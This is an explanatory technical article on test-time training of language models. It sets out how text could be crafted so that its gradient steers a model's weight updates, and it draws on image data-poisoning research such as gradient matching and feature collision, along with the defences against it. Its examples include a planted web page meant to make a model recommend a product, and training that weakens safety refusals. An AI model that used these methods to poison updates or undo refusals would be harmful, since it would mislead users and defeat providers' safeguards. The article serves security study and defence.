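# Crafting input text to produce targeted weight updates under test-time training

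## Language models that train on the text they are given

Test-time training (TTT) briefly trains a language model on the text it has just received, then uses the updated model to answer. This training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Developers of most language models freeze the weights after training and serve the same copy to everybody, so a document pasted into a chat can sway the answer but doesn't change the model. Under TTT the document also changes the weights, which creates a security problem because someone could write ordinary-looking text in order to change them.

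### Weights, loss and the gradient step

A language model is a large mathematical function, typically with billions of weights. It takes text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To produce an answer, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The letter θ stands for all the weights together, and p_θ for the probabilities they produce.

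Training means changing the weights θ so that the model predicts real text better. The usual measure of prediction is the next-token loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The sum of these losses over a text measures how badly the model predicted it. For a fixed text, this sum depends only on the weights, so it is written L(θ).

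The gradient of the loss, ∇L(θ), is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Together the entries form the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a training step goes the other way:

θ' = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here η, the learning rate, is a small positive number that sets the length of the step, and θ' is the new set of weights. Ordinary training repeats this step a huge number of times over a huge amount of text. Test-time training takes the same kind of step, perhaps once or ten times, on the text the model has just received.

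A model with a single weight, θ, can illustrate one gradient step. After the words "She ordered a cup of", the model chooses only between "tea" and "coffee", and it gives "tea" the probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0, each word has probability 0.5. If the next word in the text is "tea", the loss is 0.69 and the gradient is −0.5, so a step with η = 1 raises the weight to 0.5 and the probability of "tea" to 0.62. If the next word is "coffee", the weight falls to −0.5 and the probability of "tea" to 0.38, so the writer of the text chooses the direction of the update.

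If the model uses the same weight to complete "He paid for his", one training step on the text about her order also changes its prediction about his. Real models routinely share weights across tasks. This sharing is why training generalises, and also why a text can change the answer to a question it never mentions.

If the model in the example had already given "tea" a probability of 0.99, the gradient would have been −0.01 and the weight would hardly have moved. Text that a model predicts well produces small gradients. Models tend to predict unremarkable prose well, which makes such prose less useful to an attacker.

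### One request, from arrival to reset

Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, put the whole procedure into one expression:

θ' = T(θ, D; λ)

The operator T takes the original weights θ and some adaptation text D and returns new weights θ'. The symbol λ stands for the settings, such as the learning rate and the number of steps. If T consists of one plain gradient step, the expression reduces to the formula above. With several steps, T computes each gradient at the weights produced by the previous step.

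In a harmless case, a user pastes in a coffee machine's manual and asks how to descale the machine. The service treats the manual as D and runs the model over it to compute the loss, which is low on stock phrases and high on the odd names of the machine's parts. It computes the gradient, takes a step, and perhaps repeats this a few times. The model then writes its answer with the weights θ'. Finally, the service discards θ' and restores θ, so the next customer gets the original model. Antonelli and colleagues describe this reset as standard practice.

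The size of a weight update also depends on the optimiser. The paper's experiments used AdamW, a common optimiser that rescales each entry of the gradient by its recent size. A small gradient can therefore still produce a sizeable step, which somewhat weakens the argument that well-predicted text changes the weights little.

In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) split the input into batches of about a thousand tokens and took one gradient step per batch. An input of 128,000 tokens therefore causes about 128 successive updates, and a passage in an early batch changes the weights the model uses to process every later batch. The model also trains on its own answer once it has written enough to fill a batch. In principle, a passage that influences the start of a long answer could affect the weights a second time, through the text the model generates.

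Test-time training doesn't have to update every weight. Tandon and colleagues updated only the MLP layers in the last quarter of the network. MLP layers process each token position separately. They froze the attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens, because updating those made training unstable. They also gave each updated block a second MLP layer that stays fixed, to preserve what the model had already learned.

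LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a very common choice that takes fewer computing resources. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices beside them. For example, a square weight matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA might add to it the product of two thin matrices, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together hold about 131,000 numbers, less than one per cent as many as the original matrix. Resetting the model is easy because the service only has to drop the added matrices.

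### What the model trains on

Methods of test-time training differ mostly in where D comes from, and this decides who gets a chance to tamper with it.

The simplest source of training data is the prompt. It needs no labeling, because each token is the target for a prediction from the tokens before it. The idea predates today's chatbots and was called dynamic evaluation.

Tandon and colleagues use a toy case to explain why test-time training should help. They remove all the attention layers from a model, so that it predicts each token from only the one immediately before it. Given two tokens, the model must predict the third. It first predicts the second token from the first, compares the result with the real second token, and takes a gradient step. The updated weights hold a trace of the first token, which gives the model a kind of memory when it predicts the third.

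How well this works depends on how the developers trained the starting weights. Tandon and colleagues first applied the updates to a toy model whose earlier training had not taken them into account, and it did only slightly better than the version with no memory. It came close to a model with full attention when they trained the starting weights to do well after the updates. This training requires differentiating through the update step, which produces a "gradient of gradients". The full system, a model with three billion weights, ran 2.7 times faster than full attention on a context of 128,000 tokens.

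Another source of D is a set of examples or documents that accompany the question. Moritz Hardt and Yu Sun proposed a version of this in 2023, in which the model trains on retrieved text close to the query. In 2025 Ekin Akyürek and colleagues trained on the worked examples in few-shot tasks and did well on the abstract puzzles of the ARC benchmark. When Antonelli and colleagues recreated this setting for their attacks, they trained the model on the supplied examples and then gave it only the question, so the examples could affect the answer only through the weights. In prompt-based training, the same text serves as both training data and context, so separating the two influences takes some care.

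In test-time reinforcement learning, the model trains on rewards for its own answers. It makes several attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can come from an outside checker or from how many of the attempts agree with each other. An outsider's text affects the update indirectly, by changing which attempts the model makes. Antonelli and colleagues tested a supervised stand-in rather than this method itself. In their version, the attacker writes the opening words of the desired answer and the model trains on those, which gives the attacker much more control than real reinforcement learning would.

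A fourth form is fast weights, where certain weights serve as the model's working memory. The model updates them continually as it reads a text, often with a loss defined on its internal signals instead of on words. Tandon and colleagues' system is a borderline case because it uses the ordinary next-token loss for the same purpose.

### How far this is in use

As of late 2026, many researchers are studying test-time training of language models, but few products use it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey from July, counts 87 papers on updating weights during deployment and describes the area as growing fast. Much of the recent work tries to apply the technique to existing models. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, April 2026) turns the last matrix of a standard model's MLP blocks into fast weights, so developers do not have to retrain the model from scratch.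 *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, June 2026) reports gains of roughly three to four points on RULER, a test of long-context ability, for four released models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights.

These models are small, and their modest gains may not carry over to everyday use. In *Select-TTT*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that the benefit of the in-place method largely disappeared on realistic questions about long web material. Their own variant, which lets the user's question determine what goes into the weights, improved results on two benchmarks.

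Deployed assistants mostly remember things by writing them down. *Learning in a world of notes* (November 2026), from Engram, a company that works on memory for AI agents, calls text such as notes and wikis the main way today's agents accumulate knowledge. Engram trains models with LoRA to make better use of such notes, but it does this beforehand, and the weights don't change when a question comes in. General Catalyst's *Our Investment in Engram*, a favorable account by an investor, describes a larger ambition to train a customer's material directly into the weights so that nobody has to supply it again each session. According to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*, Engram's work with Microsoft 365 was still a pilot at the end of August. Training of this kind also raises the question of who wrote the training material, though the weights are updated less often than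 under test-time training.

A model can change its weights in use without doing test-time training. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Liu, 2026), a model with 27 billion weights diagnosed its own failures and edited the weights responsible. It became 6.6 points more accurate on problems it had not seen. The edits did not use gradients, so the methods described here do not apply to them.

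Antonelli and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that no public service had a dedicated interface for test-time training. Researchers who wanted to run it on somebody else's machines had used fine-tuning services, and Antonelli and colleagues did the same with Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker. The commercial offerings that have expanded since then are also fine-tuning services. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (October 2026) lists four basic calls (generate tokens, compute gradients, update weights, save the state) for models of between 4 billion and a trillion weights. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* advertises a comparable service in which the customer writes the training loop.

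A customer can build test-time training from such parts, but that customer already chooses what the model trains on and has no need to disguise the text. A system that trains on retrieved web pages while serving ordinary users would be a more attractive target for disguised text. For now, such systems seem to exist mainly in research code.

### The attacker's position

The user could write the adaptation text. Antonelli and colleagues study this case, in which the provider is the party at risk. The user sends a question, possibly with extra training examples, and wants the model to say something its provider has trained it to refuse.

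The attacker could also be a stranger who writes a web page, an email or a shared file and waits for a model to retrieve it, in which case the user is the victim. The stranger is in a weaker position in most respects, because they do not see the question, do not know which other documents will be in the same batch, and cannot control λ. Antonelli and colleagues had considerable control over it. They tuned the learning rate and the LoRA settings for most of their models, and on Tinker the customer sets the learning rate, the rank (the width of the thin LoRA matrices) and the number of steps. Their results therefore describe an attacker with more control than a stranger would have.

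A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute the exact gradient that any candidate text would produce. Anyone with enough hardware can do this for a model whose weights are published. For a closed model, the attacker would have to craft the text on a similar model and hope that the effect transfers. An attacker may also have partial knowledge, such as knowing that a service runs a certain published model but having to guess how many update steps it takes and which layers it updates.

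Attackers may also target the answer to a single question, the answers on a whole topic, or the model's refusals in general. Weakening refusals looks easiest. Antonelli and colleagues found that training on a plain harmful request, with no crafted text, weakened refusals in several of the smaller models. Crafting text that changes one answer precisely and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour intact is much harder. All of these attacks can affect only the answers the model gives before the reset.

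Finally, text that must get past a reader or a filter has to look ordinary. The attacks that Antonelli and colleagues ran with supplied examples do not meet this condition and were not meant to. Their training examples pair openly harmful requests with the first words of a compliant reply, so anyone glancing at them would see their purpose.

Put together, this makes an optimisation problem. Imagine that the maker of a fictional descaling powder, Brellin, wants models to answer "Brellin" when people ask how to clean a coffee machine. Write q for the question and y for the desired answer. Out of all the texts D that would pass as a normal web page, the maker looks for one that makes

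log p_θ'(y | q), where θ' = T(θ, D; λ)

as large as possible. Antonelli and colleagues set out a more general version, in which the attacker may choose the prompt and the extra training data together. They did not solve it. Optimising a set of training examples jointly was intractable, so they drew the examples at random from an existing collection, and they left the full problem for later work.

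The first open question is whether text can be optimised to produce a particular gradient. A program can adjust weights by tiny amounts because they are continuous numbers, but it can only change text by whole tokens, and most changes turn a sentence into nonsense. A text with the right gradient may not exist among those that read like a normal page, and if one does, a search may not find it.

The other question is what such a text would add to a prompt attack, which changes only the input and leaves the weights fixed. Brellin's maker has a crude alternative, after all. They can put a sentence on the page that tells any language model to recommend the powder, and hope that the model obeys. If the page stays in the prompt during the answer, the contribution of the update for a given text is the difference

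log p_θ'(y | D, q) − log p_θ(y | D, q)

that is, the same page and the same question, with the weight change and without it. Even this flatters the weight attack somewhat if D was written with the gradient in mind. A prompt attacker would have written a different page, and the fair opponent is the best page that person could come up with.

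## How gradient matching steers training with poisoned data

Researchers first learned to craft training data that produces a chosen gradient by working with photographs. This is easier with pixels than with words, because a program can brighten a pixel very slightly and keep the change if it helps. Most of this work dates from 2018 to 2020 and concerns image classifiers, models that assign a picture a label such as "otter".

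The attack is a form of data poisoning, in which someone tampers with training data so that any model later trained on it misbehaves. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to give a particular wrong answer about one picture. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a photo of an otter that the attacker wants the model to label "Labrador retriever". The attacker can alter only a small share of the training photos of Labradors, and so slightly that a person checking them would still see ordinary Labradors. They can't change the otter photo or assign false labels.

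### Two nested optimisations

Write Δ for all the pixel changes together. The victim trains on the altered data and ends up with weights θ(Δ), which depend on those changes. The attacker's problem is to

minimise L_adv(θ(Δ)) over Δ, where θ(Δ) minimises the training loss L(θ, Δ)

The adversarial loss L_adv is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to "Labrador" for the otter photo. To keep the attack inconspicuous, the attacker may alter only a small part of the training set, usually under 1%, and may change no pixel value by more than ε, typically 8 or 16 on a scale from 0 to 255.

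Δ is hard to optimize because it affects the adversarial loss only through training. To find out whether a pixel should be brighter, the attacker has to work out how the change would alter the first training step, how that would alter the gradient at the second step, and so on to the end of the run. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) puts a full run at roughly 100,000 steps in its setting. The whole calculation yields a single adjustment to the pixels and has to be repeated for the next one. It also covers only one training run, while a real victim starts from random weights and shuffles the data in an order the attacker doesn't know.

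For some older and simpler models, such as support vector machines, the inner problem has an exact solution, and researchers attacked those models directly in 2012. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) treats the other poisoning attacks it surveys as heuristics for the same nested problem.

The direct route is now more feasible than it looked in 2020. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes how to compute the metagradient, the derivative of a trained model's final score with respect to its training data, through an entire training run. The researchers altered 1,000 of 40,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten classes, and reduced a classifier's accuracy from 92.4% to 78%. The strongest earlier attack had lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

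That attack lowered the model's overall accuracy rather than targeting a single answer, and its images didn't have to look natural. It also depends on training being smooth, meaning that small changes to the data have predictable effects on the result, so the researchers modified the network to make training smooth. When they used the same images in ordinary training, the accuracy loss shrank to 10.2 points.

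### Two earlier shortcuts

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, avoided the inner problem altogether. The last layer of a classifier doesn't receive pixels. It receives features, a list of numbers that the earlier layers compute from the picture. If f computes the features, t is the target (say, an airplane) and b is an ordinary training picture (say, a frog), the attacker looks for a picture p that minimises

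|f(p) − f(t)|² + β|p − b|²

The first term pulls the features of p towards those of the airplane, and the second keeps p looking like the frog, so a person labels it "frog". When the victim trains the last layer on this label, the boundary between the classes shifts to put p on the frog side, and the airplane, whose features are close to p's, often ends up there as well.

When the victim retrained only the last layer, one such picture was enough in all 1,099 trials of a dog-versus-fish classification task. This task made the attack easier because the layer had more trainable weights (2,048) than there were training images (1,801), so it could fit every image perfectly, including the poisoned one.

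Feature collision failed when the victim retrained all the layers. The early layers then learned to tell the poison from the target, and the poison's features moved back among those of the other frog images. Shafahi and colleagues raised the success rate to about 60% by using 50 poisons and blending a faint copy of the target into each one. Huang and colleagues later measured a 0% success rate for feature collision against networks trained from random weights.

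MetaPoison returned to the nested problem and approximated it by simulating only two training steps on the poisoned data. It measures the adversarial loss after those steps and differentiates back through them to the pixels. Poisons made this way with one network worked badly on others, so Huang and colleagues averaged over 24 networks at different stages of training and regularly restarted them from new random weights. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack succeeded 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the network and the pair of classes. It was the first attack with correctly labelled images to work on deep networks trained from scratch.

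MetaPoison needed a lot of computation because each simulated step also processes clean data. Geiping and colleagues, several of whom had worked on MetaPoison, calculated that one attack takes about as much computation as 8,900 ordinary passes through the training set, although caching can reduce this.

### Matching the gradient

If the attacker could add the otter photo to the training set with the label "Labrador", training would lower the adversarial loss directly, because the gradient of that loss would be part of the training steps. The attacker isn't allowed to do this, so Witches' Brew is based on the idea that other photos might produce the same gradient.

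The attacker takes a network that somebody has already trained on clean data and keeps its weights θ fixed. They compute the adversarial gradient a = ∇L_adv(θ) from the otter photo and the false label. They then run the Labrador photos through the same network with their true labels and add up the gradients to get a sum, g. The quantity to minimise is

B(Δ) = 1 − (a · g) / (|a| |g|)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. B is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. The formula ignores the gradients' lengths because these vary enormously during training.

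Only the sum of the poisons' gradients has to match the direction of the adversarial gradient. Suppose a network has two weights and the adversarial gradient is (1, 1). Poisons with gradients (2, 0) and (0, 2) each have a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with it, but their sum, (2, 2), points in the same direction.

The program next differentiates B with respect to the pixels. This requires taking the derivative of a gradient, but it uses only one set of weights, with no simulated training steps and no clean images. The program changes each pixel in the direction that lowers B, limits the total change to each pixel to ε, and repeats this process 250 times. It runs the search eight times from different random starting points and keeps the set of poisons with the lowest B.

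Data augmentation greatly weakens the attack unless the attacker accounts for it. Most people who train image classifiers use augmentation, which randomly shifts, crops and flips the pictures so that the model doesn't depend on exact positions. Geiping and colleagues tested its effect on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, with 1% of the images poisoned and ε = 16. The attack succeeded every time against victims trained without augmentation, but only 32.5% of the time against those trained with it. When the researchers also applied random shifts, crops and flips during the search, and differentiated through them, the success rate rose to 91.25%. These are averages over ten target photos with eight victims each, and the 32.5% figure has a standard error of 12 points.

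Success fell to 40% when the researchers used 50 search steps instead of 250, and to 61.25% when they matched the gradient's length as well as its direction. Matching both worked better for very narrow networks, however.

### Why aligned gradients lower the adversarial loss

The victim is minimising the ordinary training loss L and knows nothing about the otter. Proposition 1 of the paper gives conditions under which the adversarial loss falls anyway. The victim takes an ordinary gradient step with learning rate η, and γ is the angle between ∇L and ∇L_adv. For a very short step, the adversarial loss changes by

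−η |∇L| |∇L_adv| cos γ

which is negative whenever the angle is below 90 degrees. A longer step may overshoot, because the adversarial gradient itself changes along the way. If it changes by at most C per unit of distance, overshooting adds no more than η²C|∇L|². The adversarial loss therefore falls as long as

ηC < cos γ · |∇L_adv| / |∇L|

(The published proposition inverts the last ratio, but the proof gives it as written here.) Success is still possible with poor alignment, but it requires smaller steps. At a cosine of 0.1, the largest safe step is a tenth of what it would be with perfect alignment.

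The second half of the proposition covers the whole training run. If the steps stay small enough and the cosine eventually stays above a fixed positive number, the adversarial gradient shrinks to zero. The adversarial loss can still be high where its gradient is zero, so this doesn't guarantee that the model will call the otter a Labrador. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent on the full data, while the victim models in the experiments trained with momentum on small shuffled batches.

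Its strongest assumption is that the alignment lasts. The attacker creates the alignment at a single set of weights, taken from a fully trained clean network, but the victim starts from random weights and passes through thousands of other sets during training. The angle in the proposition also involves the gradient of all the training data, and the poisons are a tiny part of that data.

Geiping and colleagues acknowledge the first gap and offer two reasons why the attack works regardless. First, if the pixels were unrestricted, the best poison would be the otter photo itself, which has the right gradient at any weights, so poisons with more freedom should carry over better. Second, while a ResNet-18 trained on poisoned data, the average cosine between its batch gradients and the adversarial gradient stayed positive throughout. In a network trained on clean data, it was positive only in the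 first phase of training and then turned negative, so ordinary training was pushing the otter away from the false label.

This supports the assumption for the networks tested but doesn't explain why it should hold elsewhere. For a single test-time update, the gradients would need to match at only one set of weights.

### How often the attack succeeds

The best-known result is on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photos. Geiping and colleagues crafted poisons with a pretrained ResNet-18 from the internet, then trained new ones from scratch on the poisoned collection. With 0.05% of the images altered and ε = 8, the attack succeeded 80% of the time. Crafting the poisons took less than four GPU hours, compared with an estimated 500 GPU days or more for MetaPoison. The ImageNet sample was small, usually ten targets with one victim model each, so 80% probably means eight out of ten.

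Gradient matching was less successful on a public benchmark. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) found in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that published success rates depended heavily on the choice of network, training method and target, so they fixed a common set of random cases with ε = 8. On the CIFAR-10 part, Geiping and colleagues crafted poisons with a ResNet-18 and tried them on three architectures. The poisons succeeded in 45% of trials on ResNet-18, 36% on the related MobileNet-V2 and 8% on VGG11, an older and quite different design. Crafting the poisons on two copies of each architecture raised the VGG11 rate to 35%.

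When Schwarzschild and colleagues tested gradient matching themselves, it succeeded 26% of the time on average across architectures, while none of the older attacks exceeded 3%. On TinyImageNet, which has more classes and larger images, gradient matching succeeded 32% of the time, compared with 44% for Bullseye Polytope, a refinement of feature collision. That comparison used only 25 trials.

Geiping and colleagues also tested the attack on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial system that trains a classifier on uploaded data without revealing the architecture to the customer. They doubled the limit on pixel changes to 32, uploaded one poisoned version of ImageNet and trained on it five times. "Labrador" was among the model's top five labels for the otter every time, but it ranked first only once, so the attack succeeded in one of five runs by the standard they used elsewhere.

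Some of their smaller experiments are relevant to an attacker who doesn't control the whole data set. When they randomly discarded half of the victim's training data, including poisons, the attack still succeeded in all five runs. With 70% discarded, it succeeded in 60% of runs. Attacking several targets at once was much harder. With the poisons kept at 1% of CIFAR-10, success fell from 90% for one target to 65% for two and 36% for four, because the same few images had to match several unrelated gradients.

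Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the largest later test in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*. They took 100 airplane photos from CIFAR-10 and tried to make the model assign each photo each of the nine wrong labels, with eight trials per photo-label pair. The average success rate was 78.94% in conditions that suit the attack, but results varied widely between pairs. The attack succeeded in all eight trials for about 59% of pairs and in fewer than 40% of trials for 17% of pairs.

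Photos were harder to target when clean networks had labelled them correctly more consistently during training. In a larger comparison, the attack succeeded 93.83% of the time on the airplanes that clean networks labelled correctly least consistently and 47.28% on those they labelled correctly most consistently. Part of this gap may be trivial, because a clean model already gave the attacker's label in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of photo and label across all ten classes. On another network, VGG-13, the most consistently correct targets were harder still, with success rates of 9% and 22% for two different false labels.

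The pattern did not hold on TinyImageNet, where the steadiest targets were sometimes easier to poison than the most confusing ones. Xu and colleagues attribute this to networks that had not learned the data well enough for the measure to be informative. Where the measure works, it suggests that an attacker who needs to change a particular answer the model has firmly learned is less likely to succeed than the averages imply.

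### Filtering and noise as defences

The usual defence in 2020 was to discard training images whose features were outliers. Geiping and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 4% of the data poisoned. The filter removed 500 images, of which 248 were poisons. Random removal would have caught 200, so they concluded that filtering was barely better than removing images at random.

Later work weakened this conclusion considerably. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) looked for the smallest group of poisons that could make an attack succeed on its own. For networks trained from scratch, about 8% of the poisons were enough. Few photos seem able to reach the required gradient within the pixel limit, so the poisons contribute less evenly than the formula for B would allow.

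Those few poisoned examples can also be detected, because after some training their gradients resemble neither those of their own class nor each other. Yang and colleagues built a defence called EPIC, which groups the examples of each class by their gradients and drops the isolated ones as training proceeds. It greatly reduced the success of gradient matching, with a small loss of accuracy. The earlier filter was poorly suited to this attack because it examined features, and the attack operates on gradients.

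EPIC's small effect on accuracy did not hold in every test. De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, tested it on transfer learning, where the victim keeps a trained network fixed and trains only a new final part, here on 50 images per class. EPIC stopped every attack, but accuracy fell from 89% to between 70% and 73% at its milder settings and collapsed at the strictest.

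Their own filter did better there. It compares the average and spread of the network's activations for an image, at many depths, with what is typical for each class. If an image labelled "ship" has activations closer to those typical of frogs, the filter discards it. Across four networks, about 4% of otherwise successful gradient-matching attacks still worked with the filter in place, and accuracy fell by a tenth of a percentage point. The filter needs an already trained network, so it doesn't yet help a victim who trains from scratch.

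The remaining defence Geiping and colleagues tested was a form of differentially private training, which limits the size of gradients and adds random noise to them so that no single example has much influence. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, had analysed poisoning attacks by the size and direction of the gradients they cause, which makes noise a natural remedy. The defence worked, but reducing the attack's success below 15% lowered the victim's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 points. To save computation, Geiping and colleagues limited the gradient of each batch rather than each example, so the result doesn't show how well the stricter method would work. They also found that an attacker who knows how much noise the victim adds can add the same amount while crafting the poisons, which makes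 the poisons more likely to work despite the noise.

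## From a poisoned training set to a single update on text

A test-time update, unlike training an image classifier from scratch, starts from the weights the developer released and may consist of a single step. If those weights are public, the attacker can compute the gradient at the step's exact starting point and use a short formula to predict roughly what the step will do.

### The effect of one step

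Here the adversarial loss L_adv(θ) is the negative log probability the model gives to the attacker's chosen answer to the target question. One plain gradient step moves the weights from θ to θ − ηg, where g is the gradient of the next-token loss on the adaptation text.

To estimate the effect on the adversarial loss, multiply the change in each weight by the rate at which L_adv rises with that weight, then add up the results. Mathematicians call such a sum of products an inner product and write it with angle brackets. For a small step,

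L_adv(θ − ηg) ≈ L_adv(θ) − η⟨∇L_adv(θ), g⟩

The inner product equals the cosine of the angle between the two gradients times their lengths, so, as in the photo attack, the chosen answer becomes more likely when the angle is below 90 degrees. Geiping and colleagues matched only the cosine, but length also matters in a single plain step at known weights, because a gradient twice as long has about twice the effect.

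The formula comes from research on tracing a model's predictions back to its training data. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, used it to find which training examples helped or hurt a given prediction. On a small network that reads handwritten digits, the predicted changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978 with the real ones. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, tested it on GPT-2, an early language model, and found errors generally below 10%. Adding the term ½η²gᵀHg, which corrects for the change in the adversarial gradient during the step, brought the errors below 4%. H is the matrix of rates at which each entry of ∇L_adv changes with each weight.

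Those tests used the small steps of ordinary training, but test-time steps can be larger. Antonelli and colleagues tuned their settings separately for each number of steps, and their LoRA learning rates for a single step were two to five times those for ten steps. The error grows with the square of the step size, so an attacker would benefit from running the real update on promising texts and measuring the result.

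Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the same expansion in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* to explain why training on a question can help a model answer it. In their version, g comes from the question, and the correct answer replaces the attacker's. On a Llama model with eight billion weights, the inner product was positive or zero in 98.75% of 400 batches of questions and answers. Text on the right subject therefore tends to move the weights in a useful direction even if nobody has crafted it. This isn't enough for an attacker, because the same update could raise the probability of the correct answer along with that of the wrong one.

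When the model takes several small steps, the total effect is roughly the sum of the separate inner products. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply this to a chat service that keeps its updates from one message to the next. However, they had a language model write the messages and did not optimise them for their gradients.

### The full problem

The appendix to Antonelli and colleagues' paper states the general attack as a nested optimisation:

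maximise log p_θ'(y | x) over x in A and ψ in Ψ, where θ' = T(θ, (x, ψ); λ)

Here y is the answer the attacker wants, and x is the prompt. The set A contains every prompt the attacker may make from the original request, for example by rephrasing it or adding words at the end. ψ is the extra training data, and Ψ is the set of data the service would accept. T is the update and λ its settings, as before.

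Each form of test-time training corresponds to a different choice of Ψ. If Ψ allows no extra data, the model trains on the prompt alone. Allowing a few questions with the beginnings of answers gives the few-shot attack, and allowing only the opening words of an answer to the prompt itself gives the stand-in for reinforcement learning.

The prompt is both the training data and the question the updated model answers, so changing a word in it affects the answer in two ways. These effects can conflict, since a phrase that works well as an instruction may produce a useless gradient.

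The problem has the same structure as image poisoning, but the inner part, simulating the training, is far smaller. The MetaPoison attack on image classifiers approximated a whole training run by simulating two steps. Antonelli and colleagues' updates took between one and ten steps, so a similar simulation could cover the entire update. The outer part, searching over words, remains hard. Antonelli and colleagues took only what they call a first step, combining an existing adversarial prompt with test-time training.

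A stranger who plants a web page can choose only ψ, because the user writes the question. The stranger would therefore have to maximise the average of log p_θ'(y | q) over the questions q that users are likely to ask. In the one-step formula, the average of those questions' gradients then replaces the single adversarial gradient. Photo poisons became much less reliable when they had to work on several unrelated targets. Different wordings of one question probably have more similar gradients than unrelated photos do, so reliability may drop less here.

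### A model with two weights

We can check the formula by hand on a very small model that answers only "yes" or "no". The model turns the text before the answer into a pair of numbers, h, and gives "yes" the probability σ(w·h), where w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training changes only the two weights in w, which start at (−2, 0).

The target question has h = (1, 0), so the model gives "yes" a probability of σ(−2) = 0.119. The attacker wants to raise this probability but cannot train the model on the target question. They have a different text that ends in "yes" and has h = (0.6, 0.8). The model gives that ending a probability of σ(−1.2) = 0.231.

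For a text that ends in "yes" with predicted probability p, the gradient is −(1 − p)h. The two gradients are therefore

g = −0.769 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.461, −0.615)

∇L_adv = −0.881 × (1, 0) = (−0.881, 0)

Their cosine is 0.6. With η = 1, the formula predicts that the adversarial loss will fall by 0.881 × 0.461 = 0.406. The actual step moves the weights to (−1.539, 0.615) and raises the target's probability of "yes" to 0.177. The loss falls from 2.127 to 1.733, a drop of 0.394. With the correction term, the predicted drop is 0.395.

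Further steps on the same text have less and less effect:

| Step | Probability of "yes" in the attacker's text before the step | Length of the step | Target's probability of "yes" after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.231 | 0.769 | 0.177 |
| 2 | 0.394 | 0.606 | 0.236 |
| 3 | 0.544 | 0.456 | 0.289 |
| 4 | 0.653 | 0.347 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.727 | 0.273 | 0.371 |

The steps shrink because the model learns to predict the attacker's text, which leaves less error to learn from. Feng and colleagues observed the same fall in error in real models. In one test, most messages in a chat repeated the same instruction with different details. The typical loss per token fell from between 3.1 and 3.9 at the second update, depending on the model, to between 1.5 and 2.0 at the fourth.

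After five steps, "no" is still the more likely answer. If the software picks words at random according to their probabilities, the user will see "yes" 37% of the time instead of 12%. If it always picks the most likely word, the user will see no difference until the eleventh step.

### Which texts push the right way

The predicted drop in the example is the product of three numbers, 0.881 × 0.769 × 0.6. The first is the model's error on the target, the second is its error on the attacker's text, and the third measures how similar the model's internal representations of the two texts are. If the attacker's text had ended in "no", its error would have had the opposite sign, and one step would have lowered the target's probability of "yes" to 0.105.

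Real networks have the same structure, layer by layer. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, describe a standard way of computing the inner product of two gradients without storing either one:

⟨∇L_adv, g⟩ = Σ (δ_text · δ_target)(a_text · a_target), summed over the layers

The vector a contains a layer's inputs, and δ contains the error signal passed back to that layer during training. For a passage of many words, the sum also runs over every pair of positions, one in the adaptation text and one in the target. A useful passage therefore puts the model in an internal state similar to its state when it answers the target question. The next word in the passage must then be one that the model gives too little probability and that pushes its output in the same direction as the wanted answer.

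The two texts don't have to share any wording. Wang and colleagues found that a training text still contributed significantly to the prediction of a complete rewrite on the same topic. This helps an attacker who wants to keep the target question out of the input text.

### Surprise, and how Adam changes its importance

The second factor, the model's error on the adaptation text, limits how ordinary that text can be. Suppose the attacker's text has the same h, but the second weight is large enough that the model already gives the text's final "yes" a probability of 0.99. The cosine is still 0.6, but one plain step moves the target's probability only from 0.1192 to 0.1198.

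Hu and colleagues confirmed that texts the model predicts poorly contribute more to test-time learning. Their method therefore gives extra weight to texts with a high loss and skips those whose loss is below a threshold, so a page the model predicts well enough would cause no update.

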